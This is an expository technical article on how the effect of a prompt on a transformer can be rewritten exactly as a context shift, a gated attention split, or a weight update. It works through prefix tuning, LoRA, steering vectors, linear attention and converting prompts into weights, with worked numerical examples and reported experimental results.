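# Formal equivalences between attending to a prompt and shifting activations or weights

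## Attention, prompts, steering vectors and weight updates

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and predicts the next one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. People can change such a model's behavior by writing an instruction in the prompt, adding a vector to its internal state while it runs (steering), or changing its weights through further training (fine-tuning). Several mathematical results show that, at any given token, a prompt has the same effect as adding a particular vector or making a particular change to the weights. Some researchers conclude that prompting is a kind of steering or fine-tuning. Whether that follows depends on details of how a transformer handles a prompt.

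### Inside a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are usually pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), which describes the architecture in pseudocode, gives each token in the vocabulary its own column in an embedding matrix. The model looks up that column and, in many versions, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the token's starting hidden state, a list of numbers whose length is the width of the model. That width is 512 in the original transformer and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3 model.

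A stack of blocks then updates these states. Each block has an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network, the MLP, and each of the two adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, a token that enters a block with state h goes through two additions:

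h′ = h + Attention(h, states of earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last block, the model multiplies the final state by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each hidden state into a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token it may attend to, and averages the values using the results as weights:

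aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total of the exponentials, so its outputs are positive and add up to one. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token with a score of 2 is added in front, it gets a weight of about 0.40, and the other three weights drop to about 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. All three shrink by the same factor, which is why attention can be split exactly into a context part and a remainder.

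GPT-style models also apply a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the scores of later tokens to −∞, so that their exponentials are zero. The keys and values of a prompt therefore do not depend on anything written after it. The model can compute them once and reuse them for every later token, which needs only its own query to attend to the prompt.

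A real attention layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The original transformer had eight heads, each using vectors of length 64. Vaswani and colleagues join the head outputs end to end and multiply the result by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and adding the results. Each head has its own softmax, so the same prompt can receive most of the attention in one head and almost none in another.

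The MLP works on each token separately. In its plain form it computes W′g(Wz + b) + b′, where z is its input, W and W′ are weight matrices, b and b′ are constant vectors, and g is a nonlinear function such as max(0, ·), applied to each entry. W matters most in what follows because it is the first weight matrix applied to the attention output.

Normalization rescales a hidden state. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm is a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean. The original transformer normalized after each layer, but Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models consistently normalize before each layer. Normalization complicates the algebra because the divisor depends on the state itself,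 so a vector added to the residual stream does not reach the next layer unchanged.

Embedding, MLP, normalization and unembedding all act on one token at a time. Once the later tokens are fixed, then, attention is the only route by which a prompt can affect what the model computes at them. (When the model is generating text the prompt also affects which tokens come next, and these become input in turn.)

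### Three ways to get a polite reply

A shop that uses a language model to answer customers might find that the model's reply to "Where is my parcel?" is correct but curt.

The easiest way to get a polite answer is to put "Answer politely." in front of the question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, use the term in-context learning for specifying a task this way, with an instruction, demonstrations, or both. They gave GPT-3 an instruction alone, one demonstration, or typically 10 to 100 demonstrations, and updated no weights in any setting. They meant the term to stay neutral on whether the model learns something new from the prompt or recognizes a pattern from training. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, extend it to any case where earlier context non-trivially improves later predictions, and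 they observe that most theoretical work has looked only at prompts made of input–output pairs. This difference in scope matters here because the exact identities cover any prompt, including the politeness instruction, whereas much of the experimental work on synthetic tasks uses lists of worked examples.

The shop could also fine-tune the model on customer questions with polite answers, adjusting the weights by gradient descent until those answers became more probable. The model would then need no instruction. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes W₀z + BAz. (The matrix A is unrelated to the attention output A(C,x) defined below.) The rank of the change is at most the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. *BaLoRA* (2026),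 a Bayesian variant, starts from the same equation.

A rank-one change, the extreme case, is a single column times a single row, uvᵀ. Applied to an input z, it gives u(v·z), so the output always lies along u and the input affects only the scalar v·z that multiplies it. A full 12,288 by 12,288 matrix has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one change to it takes 24,576 numbers to specify.

Activation steering changes the hidden states and leaves the weights and the prompt as they are. A common method, used in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), is to run the model on texts that have the desired property, average the hidden states at some layer, and subtract the average for a more general sample of texts. The shop would do this with polite messages, then add the resulting vector z to the hidden states while the model writes its answer, so that a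 state h becomes h + αz, where α sets the strength. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, call this constant activation steering when the vector and the strength are the same at every position steered. The effect of an instruction can vary by position, because each token in the reply has its own query and so takes its own mixture of values from "Answer politely."

### Notation

The symbols follow Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, with small simplifications.

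| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| C | The context, i.e. the tokens whose effect the algebra rewrites |
| x | The query token, at which one examines the computation; usually the last token before the prediction |
| A(C,x) | The attention layer's output at x with the context present |
| A(x) | The attention layer's output at x with the context absent |
| A(C,x) − A(x) | The context shift, which Dherin and colleagues call the context vector |
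| W | The first weight matrix of the MLP |

In the parcel example, C is "Answer politely." and x is the last token of the customer's question. The rest of the question is there with or without C, so A(x) is shorthand for attention over x and whatever else remains. Deleting C would also move those tokens to earlier positions, so the comparison has to hold their positions fixed, at least in models that add a position vector to each token.

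Papers differ in how they define the attention output and how they measure the prompt's effect at a given layer. The simplest derivations feed the attention output straight into the MLP. For realistic blocks, Dherin and colleagues let A stand for the attention output after the residual addition and normalization. The query token's state entering the first layer is the same with and without the context, but by the tenth layer nine rounds of attention have already altered it. Heyman and Vandeputte distinguish two ways to measure the prompt's effect. The accumulated difference compares a run with the prompt to a separate run without it. The local difference keeps the already prompted states entering a layer and removes the prompt's contribution at that layer only. The context shift is a local difference. A steering vector computed from two separate runs is an accumulated difference and need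 not resemble the context shift.

### The question

A prompt does not change the weights W. The context shift is defined as the difference between A(C,x) and A(x), so anyone who knows the shift can remove the context, add the shift to A(x), and get the same attention output. Algebra also turns the shift into a rank-one change to W. Does it follow that a vector or a weight change can replace the prompt?

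For every query token x, there is a vector that reproduces the prompt's effect, but that vector depends on x. Computing a vector once and then discarding the instruction works only if a single vector reproduces the effect at every query token, which is a much stronger claim. Weights have the same problem, because the algebra gives a different W for each token, while a fine-tuned model uses a single W for all its inputs.

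Researchers who work on these identities know this, though they sometimes conclude more than it justifies. Dherin and colleagues call their weight change implicit, meaning that the prompted model gives the same output as a different computation that never runs. Yet they suggest in their conclusion that steering vectors and rank-one model edits intervene on "the same fundamental mechanism" that the model uses to adapt to a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte describe in-context learning as activation steering that the model carries out itself, and add that the steering function is complex and depends on the model's weights, both versions of the prompt and the response so far.

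### Four kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence on this question consists of exact identities, which follow from the architecture alone and hold for any weights and any text. The equivalence between joining head outputs and summing them is a small example. Such an identity needs no experimental support beyond a check that rounding errors stay small. But because it also holds for a useless network with random weights, it cannot by itself explain why a trained model makes good use of a prompt.

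A construction proves that suitable weights exist. The researcher picks the matrices by hand so that the transformer carries out some procedure, such as a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Dherin and colleagues include one for a simplified form of attention, and rightly call it an existence proof. A construction shows that the architecture can carry out the procedure, but training might never produce those weights or any that behave like them.

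Measurements use the weights that training actually produced. One could run the model over a polite reply with and without the instruction to be polite, and record how far the hidden states differ at each token. Or one could compare the change that a prompt induces with the change that fine-tuning induces, for instance by the angle between them. The results depend on the measure used. Two changes can point in similar directions and still lead to different answers, and a similarity score means little without the score for an unrelated pair as a baseline.

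In an intervention, researchers alter the running model and examine its output. For the shop, that means removing "Answer politely.", adding the vector, and checking whether the replies are polite and still tell the customer where the parcel is. This is the most direct test of whether the vector can replace the instruction, because it uses inputs that played no part in computing the vector. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because a vector could make the replies polite through a different internal process than the instruction does.

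## Splitting attention into a context part and a remainder

A context shrinks the attention weights of the tokens after it by a common factor, just as the fourth token did in the earlier softmax example. He, Ma and colleagues used this in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) to analyze prefix tuning, which Li and Liang had introduced that year. Prefix tuning freezes a model's weights and trains extra key and value vectors, which go before the real tokens' keys and values in every attention layer. The attention output is then a weighted average of two ordinary attention outputs, one over the real tokens and one over the prefix.

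### The derivation

Take a single attention head and a query token x. Let sᵢ be the scaled score between the query of x and the key of token i. For any group of tokens G, define two sums over its members:

Z(G) = Σ exp(sᵢ)

N(G) = Σ exp(sᵢ)vᵢ

Attention over G alone gives N(G)/Z(G), an average of the values in G. Now let C be the context and R the remaining tokens that x attends to, including x itself. Without the context, the head's output is

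A(x) = N(R) / Z(R)

With the context, the sums run over both groups:

A(C,x) = (N(R) + N(C)) / (Z(R) + Z(C))

Write c(x) for N(C)/Z(C), the context average, which is what the head would output if x attended to the context alone. Then N(R) = Z(R)A(x) and N(C) = Z(C)c(x), and substituting these gives

A(C,x) = (Z(R)A(x) + Z(C)c(x)) / (Z(R) + Z(C))

The gate is the context's share of the total, λ(x) = Z(C) / (Z(R) + Z(C)). The remaining tokens have the share 1 − λ(x), so

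A(C,x) = (1 − λ(x))A(x) + λ(x)c(x)

This is the result of He and colleagues. (In their notation C stands for the real tokens, which are R here.)

The derivation holds wherever the context's keys and values came from, as long as a token's score depends on the query and that token, and not on which other tokens are present. Training could have produced the keys and values, as in prefix tuning, or the model could have computed them from the words "Answer politely." *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) gives the same split for ordinary added tokens, with a fixed positional term in each score.

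Engineers also use this rule to save computation. *Hydragen* (2024), which presents a method for serving many requests that share a prompt, proves the rule for any two blocks of keys and values. *Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation* (2026) applies it repeatedly to process a long prefix in blocks and merge the results without loss. Merging requires each block's average and its Z. Both depend on the query, so a stored result is exact only for the query that produced it.

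### The shift and the gate

Subtracting A(x) from both sides gives the context shift:

A(C,x) − A(x) = λ(x)(c(x) − A(x))

One can therefore describe the context as adding a vector that includes the term −λ(x)A(x), which constant steering lacks. This term removes part of what the head would output without the context. It arises because attention weights sum to one, so any weight on the context reduces the total weight on the other tokens.

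*LIVE* (2024), a method for visual question answering, treats the context average itself as a "shift" vector, with a coefficient that measures the context's influence, and then learns a general shift direction to replace it. In the exact formula, however, the shift runs from A(x) toward c(x), so the vector to add would change whenever A(x) or the gate did, even if the context average were the same for every query.

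A small example has one context token, with key (1,0) and value (0,2). The query token has key (0,0) and value (1,0), and there are no other tokens. Leaving out the division by √d, each token's weight before normalization is exp(q·k). For the query q = (ln 3, 0):

Z(C) = exp(ln 3) = 3 and Z(R) = exp(0) = 1

λ(x) = 3 / (1 + 3) = 3/4

A(x) = (1, 0) and c(x) = (0, 2)

shift = 3/4 × ((0, 2) − (1, 0)) = (−0.75, 1.5)

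A(C,x) = (1, 0) + (−0.75, 1.5) = (0.25, 1.5)

The context token's value is zero in the first coordinate, yet including the token lowers that coordinate of the output from 1 to 0.25. Adding λ(x)c(x) without scaling down A(x) would give (1, 1.5) instead.

The gate also depends on the number of tokens on each side. A second copy of the context token would raise Z(C) to 6 and the gate to 6/7, but the context average would stay at (0,2). With only one copy, eight more remaining tokens with key (0,0) would raise Z(R) to 9 and lower the gate to 1/4. *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024) hypothesizes that adding demonstrations to a prompt can lower performance by drawing attention away from the question. Added demonstrations do enlarge the gate and leave less attention for the question, at least within one layer, because every added token contributes a positive amount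 to Z(C), but whether the lost attention lowers performance is an empirical question.

In a layer with many heads, the shift is the sum of λₕ(x)Wₕ(cₕ(x) − Aₕ(x)), where h indexes the heads and Wₕ is the head's slice of the output matrix. Each head has its own gate λₕ(x), so the layer generally has no single gate.

### Prefix tuning, adapters and low-rank updates

He et al. split attention this way to compare prefix tuning with LoRA (the low-rank weight change described earlier) and adapters, two other methods that train far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. An adapter is a small network with one narrow hidden layer, which engineers insert into a frozen model and train on its own. In the table below, x is the state that enters a component of the model, h is that component's original output, D is a matrix that maps to a few dimensions, and U is a matrix that maps back up.

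| Method | Added vector Δh | New output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix tuning | U softmax(Dx) | (1 − λ(x))h + λ(x)Δh |
| Adapter | U max(0, Dh) | h + Δh |
| LoRA | UDx | h + sΔh, with s constant |

For prefix tuning, the rows of D are the prefix keys multiplied by the head's query matrix, and the columns of U are the prefix values. The prefix length therefore corresponds to the width of an adapter's hidden layer.

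The split is exact, but prefix tuning only resembles an adapter. It has a gate and a softmax, which the adapter lacks. It computes its addition from the layer's input, in parallel with the layer, whereas the usual adapter works on the layer's output. It also acts on each head separately. The gate's denominator includes the remaining tokens' keys, so a prefix's contribution at x depends on the rest of the text, unlike an adapter's. He and colleagues label the context part as independent of the real tokens, which is true of c(x) given the query, but not of the gate λ(x) that multiplies it.

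The experiments used BART, mBART and RoBERTa, which are old and small by current standards. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a prefix amounting to 0.5% of the model's parameters reached 86.3% accuracy, against 87.6% for full fine-tuning. The gap was larger in English–Romanian translation, where a prefix of 200 vectors scored 35.6 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) and full fine-tuning scored 37.3. Lengthening the prefix to 512 vectors lowered the score to 35.1.

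They also removed the gate, replacing the gated average with plain addition. With a prefix of 30 vectors, this lowered the translation score from 35.2 to 34.9. The loss is small, but training could adapt the prefix to the missing gate. An ordinary prompt isn't trained, so the result doesn't justify dropping the gate when replacing a prompt with a vector.

Other differences in the table mattered more. Parallel adapters beat sequential ones in every comparison. When the trained parameters were only 0.1% of the model, an adapter that acted on each head separately scored 35.3 in translation, while one that acted on the whole attention output scored 33.7. When more parameters were trained, modifying the MLP worked better than modifying the attention layer. He and colleagues combined a short prefix with a scaled parallel adapter on the MLP and scored 37.5, about the same as full fine-tuning, while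 training 6.7% as many parameters. The common form was useful for designing methods, but methods that share it still performed quite differently.

In *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective*, Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2023) repeated the derivation for image models and extended it to prompt tuning, in which the learned vectors enter as tokens and so have their own queries. These models have no causal mask, so the prompt tokens also attend to the image, and their later states depend on it. In their tests on CIFAR-100, an image classification dataset, prefix tuning scored 90.95% in its original, joint form and 91.01% in the split form. The two forms are mathematically equal, so the difference presumably comes from variation between training runs.

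### Moving the prefix out of the softmax

Prefix tuning later fell out of favor, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, attribute this to the gate. A prefix has a fixed length but has to work with inputs of every length. If the prefix is long and the input short, the gate is close to one and the model loses information about the input. If the input is long, as when a model writes out its reasoning, the gate is close to zero and the prefix has little effect.

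The evidence comes from comparing the hidden states of prefix-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B with those of the original model, on a similarity scale where identical states score 1. The score fell from 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors to 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, while a LoRA version scored 0.998. Longer prefixes therefore changed the hidden states more, which fits the explanation but doesn't link the larger changes to lower accuracy.

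Their remedy starts from the split form. (Their λ is the weight on the input, i.e. 1 − λ(x) here.) They replace the gate by a constant, so that the balance no longer depends on the number of tokens on each side. Next they approximate exp(q·k) by a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a fixed function. The prefix then enters only through sums that do not involve the query. Finally they put a trainable matrix M in place of those sums and drop both the constant and the normalization, which leaves

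output = A(x) + Mᵀφ(q)

A(x) now keeps its full strength regardless of the length of the prefix or the input. The added term still varies with the query, but it is no longer attention over any set of tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that if φ were a small trained layer, the term would amount to an MLP alongside attention, close to the parallel adapter of He and colleagues.

They trained each method on one example per class and averaged accuracy over five trials:

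| Model and task | Prefix tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, emotions in comments | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, topics of encyclopedia entries | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, questions about dates | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, emotions in comments | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, topics of encyclopedia entries | 82.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
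| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, questions about dates | 52.0% | 61.4% | 76.6% |

On average, the new method beat prefix tuning by 29.4 points and LoRA by 8.1. After training on a larger set of 50,000 examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 62.5% on the Minerva-Math problems with the new method and 23.9% with LoRA.

These gains are large, but they don't show that the gate was the problem, because the new method also changes the similarity function and the number of things the added term can express. A direct test would keep the prefix as it is and change only the gate. Wang and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and acknowledge that they have not thoroughly tested its parts separately. The 5.6% in the first row may also mean that the prefix barely trained, since guessing evenly among the emotion task's 28 labels would score 3.6%. The older experiment by He and colleagues did isolate the gate,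 and removing it made results slightly worse.

### From one layer to many

The identity requires the layer's inputs to stay fixed. A separate run without the context does not meet this condition beyond the first layer, because the queries, keys and values of x and the other remaining tokens differ from those in the run with the context. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* warns that in a model with many layers, the remainder term need not equal the output for a separate prompt without the demonstrations.

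Let A⁰(x) be the layer's output in such a separate run. Adding and subtracting A(x) gives

A(C,x) − A⁰(x) = λ(x)(c(x) − A(x)) + (A(x) − A⁰(x))

The left side is the accumulated difference, and the first term on the right is the context shift. The second term is the effect of the changes earlier layers have made to the remaining tokens.

The two differences can point in opposite directions. For a contrived case, suppose that the worked example above takes place in a later layer, and that without the context the query token's own value there would have been (0, 2) instead of (1, 0). The context shift is still (−0.75, 1.5), but the accumulated difference is (0.25, 1.5) − (0, 2) = (0.25, −0.5), which is the context shift multiplied by −1/3. Using this difference, extracted from two separate runs, as the context shift would therefore push the layer's output in the wrong direction.

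In *ICL-R*, Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026) break the accumulated difference down further, into a sum of four terms, for models that take images and text. The terms represent the change in attention weights among the query's own tokens, the change in those tokens' values, the product of the two changes, and the information that comes directly from the demonstrations. In the first layer the values have not changed and all those weights have shrunk by the factor 1 − λ(x), so the four terms reduce to the context shift.

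There is some evidence that the changes to other tokens matter in trained models. With the states held fixed, a prefix cannot alter the relative attention among the real tokens, because it shrinks all their attention weights by the same factor. But when Wang and colleagues discarded the attention on the prefix in the final layer of prefix-tuned models and rescaled the rest, the pattern differed clearly from the original model's. Since the model's weights were frozen, the difference must have come from states that the prefix had changed in earlier layers. The comparison covered only one text from each of two datasets.

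Qiu and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They trained small modules to reproduce the effect of demonstrations in a model that received only the question. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge, modules that corrected only the attention weights reached 56.9% accuracy. Modules of the same total rank that also corrected the values reached 62.5%. One would expect this gain if changed values carry part of the effect, but corrected values can also make up for information that the missing demonstrations would have supplied. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

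The distinction matters when deleting a context and adding vectors in its place. Adding the right context shift in every attention layer, at every token after the context, reproduces the prompted run exactly. After the first layer, all the states match those of the prompted run, so the second layer computes A(x) from the correct states and the context shift turns it into A(C,x). The same holds for each later layer. Adding accumulated differences instead still gives the correct output in the first layer. The second layer again computes A(x) from the corrected states, but the added vector was measured from A⁰(x), so the change in the states is counted twice and the output is off by A(x) − A⁰(x). Adding a single accumulated difference to the residual stream after one layer, at every token, avoids the double counting and makes the states correct at that point, but the later layers still lack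 the context's keys and values.

Approximate methods can work well despite this. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, run a model with and without demonstrations and record the accumulated difference in each attention layer's output. They then fit a weight change for each layer that predicts this difference from the run without demonstrations, and apply all the changes together. This seems to risk double counting, although they also scale the changes by an adjustable overall strength, which could offset some of it. On twelve classification tasks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 73.5% without demonstrations, 78.6% with them and 80.7% with the weight changes. An exact copy of the prompted computation would also score 78.6%, so the modified model is presumably computing something else, perhaps with help from the 25 labeled examples per class used for fitting.

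## Linear attention as a weight update

In softmax attention, the context shift depends on the gate, and therefore on every other token that the query attends to. Linear attention has no softmax and therefore no gate, so the context adds the same matrix to the layer's computation for every query. Gradient descent changes a linear layer's weights by a matrix of the same form, which is why some researchers describe prompting as a kind of fine-tuning.

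### The dual form

A linear layer computes y = Wx. On a training input xₜ, the entry of W in row i and column j affects only the i-th output, in proportion to the j-th entry of xₜ. The gradient of the loss L with respect to W is therefore (∂L/∂y)xₜᵀ, a column times a row, so each training step makes a rank-one update. Let eₜ = −η ∂L/∂y be the error signal at step t, where η is the learning rate. After T steps from initial weights W₀, the weights are

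W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

and the output for a new input x is

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ·x)

The sum on the right is linear attention over the training examples. The new input is the query, the training inputs are the keys, and the error signals are the values. Each attention weight is a plain dot product, so it can be negative, and the weights need not add up to one. If x is orthogonal to every training input, every attention weight is zero and the layer returns W₀x, the same output as before training.

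This dual form is exact for any linear layer in a network trained by gradient descent, whatever the loss. But the training examples alone do not determine the values, because each error signal depends on the network's weights at that step, and therefore on all earlier examples.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) states the result in terms of attention and credits the mathematics to a 1964 paper by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer on the perceptron, an early neural network. A trained perceptron's weights are a weighted sum of its training inputs, so one can classify a new input by comparing it with those inputs instead of using the weights. This equivalence later became a textbook result in work on support vector machines.

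Research on fast weights used the same algebra in the other direction, to turn stored pairs into a matrix. In the early 1990s Schmidhuber designed systems in which one network, with slowly learned weights, changes the weights of a second network while it runs. At each step the slow network produces two vectors and adds their outer product to the fast network's weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that attention without softmax does the same thing. Token i updates a matrix S and then applies it to its own query:

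Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ

outputᵢ = Sᵢqᵢ

The slow weights are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and S holds the fast weights. Since S has a fixed size, the layer's memory does not grow with the length of the text, but its capacity is limited. If the keys have d entries, at most d of them can be orthogonal to one another. Once the layer has stored more than d key-value pairs, some keys must overlap, and a query that matches one key also retrieves part of another key's value.

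### Finding the training examples behind an output

Irie and colleagues used the dual form to look for the training examples that a network relies on. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and recorded the inputs to each linear layer. The 3,000 training steps of 128 images each produced 384,000 keys per layer. For each test image, they computed the attention weight on every key and added up the weights by digit.

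When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the largest total matched its answer 75.1% of the time in the first layer and 84.7% in the last. When the network was wrong, the digit with the largest total in the last layer still matched its answer 60.1% of the time. The complete dual form would reproduce each layer's output exactly, but these totals don't always match the network's answer because they leave out the error signals and the initial weights.

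A second experiment trained the network on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The sum in the dual form still includes every digit example. Accuracy fell because the clothing examples interfere, and masking them would restore the earlier network. In one case, the network classified a clear "1" as a "3" after its last layer put the most weight on dresses, which have label 3 in the clothing set.

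They also tried a small recurrent language model trained on Wikipedia text. For a test passage about an ironclad warship, the three training passages with the highest weights were also about warships and had a similar sentence structure. A similarly structured sentence about a singer was not among the top matches. The method requires recording the inputs during training, so it cannot be used to analyze an existing model, and its storage grows with every example.

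### Running the dual form backwards

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, start from attention and derive a weight update. They drop the softmax and the division by √d, an approximation they make "for ease of qualitative analysis". Let R be the remaining tokens, as before. The attention output then splits into two sums:

A(C,x) = (Σ_R vᵢkᵢᵀ)q + (Σ_C vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = (W_zero + ΔW)q

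W_zero is the matrix that the remaining tokens produce without the context, and ΔW is the sum of the context's value–key outer products. (This W is not the first matrix of the MLP. The change here takes place inside the attention layer.)

Suppose the context is a single token with key (1,0) and value (0,2). Then

ΔW = (0,2)ᵀ(1,0) = [[0,0],[2,0]]

For the query (3,0), linear attention gives the context token a weight of 3 and returns 3 × (0,2) = (0,6). Multiplying the query by ΔW also gives (0,6). A second copy of the token would double ΔW and therefore the shift, whereas the gate in softmax attention can never exceed one. The remaining tokens contribute W_zero q with or without the context.

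ΔW depends only on the context's keys and values, which later tokens cannot affect because of the causal mask, so it is the same for every query in that layer. The vector it adds, however, depends on the query. The query (3,0) receives a shift of (0,6), the query (1,0) a shift of (0,2), and the query (0,1) no shift. So even in this simplest case, a fixed matrix can replace the context within a layer, but adding a constant steering vector cannot, except for queries that ΔW maps to the same vector.

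With exponential weights, the context's contribution is no longer a fixed matrix applied to the query. A query of (0,0) gives the context token a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the context contributes (0,2) before normalization, whereas any matrix would map that query to zero. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials also brings back the gate, which depends on the remaining tokens.

Many linear-attention models fall between these two cases. They use φ(q)·φ(k) in place of the exponential, as PrefixMemory-Tuning does, but still normalize. Schlag and colleagues write this version with a matrix S = Σvᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ and a vector z = Σφ(kᵢ). Splitting both sums into context and remainder gives

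A(C,x) = (S_R + S_C)φ(q) / ((z_R + z_C)·φ(q))

S_C and z_C are the same for every query, so together they summarize the context exactly in a fixed size. But in a normalized layer the output is a ratio, and the context again reduces the weight on the remaining tokens by an amount that depends on the query. The context's effect is therefore not equivalent to a constant ΔW.

### Values and error signals

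Dai and colleagues call the context's values "meta-gradients", by analogy with the error signals in the dual form, and propose understanding in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. They support this with experiments that compare the two in pretrained models. The algebra alone is much weaker evidence. In gradient descent, an error signal measures how the loss changes with the layer's output. A value in attention is the token's hidden state times a matrix, and the derivation contains no target, loss or comparison with the layer's current output.

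One can always supply a loss afterwards. For any keys and values, take

L(W) = −Σ vᵢ·(Wkᵢ)

One step of gradient descent on this loss with a learning rate of one adds exactly Σvᵢkᵢᵀ to the weights. This also holds for a network with random weights. The loss is a poor training objective because it has no minimum, since larger outputs in the direction of the values always lower it. To say that a prompt trains the model on its task, one has to show that the values act as errors on that task. They can do so with particular weights. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a construction in which linear attention reproduces one gradient step on a regression problem, but warns against treating it as an explanation of real models.

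*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) goes further and presents even softmax attention as exactly one gradient step in a separate reference model. The same gap remains, because a step in that model does not necessarily reduce the error on the task in the prompt.

Schlag and colleagues propose an update that does contain an error. Before storing a new pair, the layer computes the value that S currently returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference:

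Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + β(vᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁kᵢ)kᵢᵀ

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960. It is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Skᵢ − vᵢ‖², with a learning rate β between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. Suppose a later token has the same key (1,0) as the context token above, but the value (0,5). Plain linear attention adds the two values and returns (0,7) for that key. The delta rule with β = 1 retrieves the stored value (0,2), adds the difference (0,3) to it, and returns (0,5).

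Here the layer does perform gradient descent, but on the task of associating keys with values, which need not be the task the user cares about. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied layers whose fast weights form a small network, which the model trains on keys and values while it processes a text. Extra training steps at inference lowered the small network's loss but made the models worse at their actual tasks.

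They then retrained models from scratch with the sign of the inner update reversed, so that each step worsened the fit to the stored pairs. A language model's perplexity fell from 16.43 to 16.19 (lower is better), and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34% to 79.61%. Using keys in place of queries also made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the query is used to look up a stored value.

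Liu and colleagues show that these layers also have the form of linear attention, and that the learned value matrix can absorb the change of sign, which makes the reversal less surprising. In the language model, the inner loss was an inner product like the one above, and reversing its sign has the same effect as replacing every v with −v. So for such a loss, whether the layer is "learning" or "unlearning" the pairs is a matter of convention. This argument doesn't cover the delta rule, because reversing its update would amplify the stored value instead of correcting it, and no change to the value matrix undoes that.

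### Storing a prompt as parameters

If ΔW is the same for every query, we should be able to save it and delete the prompt. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed how to do this in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*. They first tried to absorb the prompt into the existing key and value matrices, but found that this is impossible in general. If the hidden states of the remaining tokens were all zero, their keys and values would be zero for any choice of those matrices, but the prompt would still contribute its ΔW.

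Dai and colleagues compare prompting with fine-tuning that changes only the key and value matrices, and write both as W_zero plus an update. The fine-tuning update acts through the remaining tokens, so it varies with the question, but the prompt's update does not. So no fine-tuning of this kind can match the prompt on every input, even without softmax.

Chen and colleagues therefore add a new parameter to each attention layer, a bias matrix equal to the sum of the prompt's key–value products (S_C in the formula above). The layer adds this matrix to the matching sum for the remaining tokens. Normalized layers also get a second bias, z_C, for the denominator. Both biases are computed by running the prompt through the model once and saving the sums at every layer. The method requires a causal mask and a denominator that splits into a prompt part and a remainder. It is simplest with relative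 positions, where rotating the saved matrix compensates for the missing tokens. Applying the biases in every layer does not count the prompt twice, because they contain only the prompt's own contribution.

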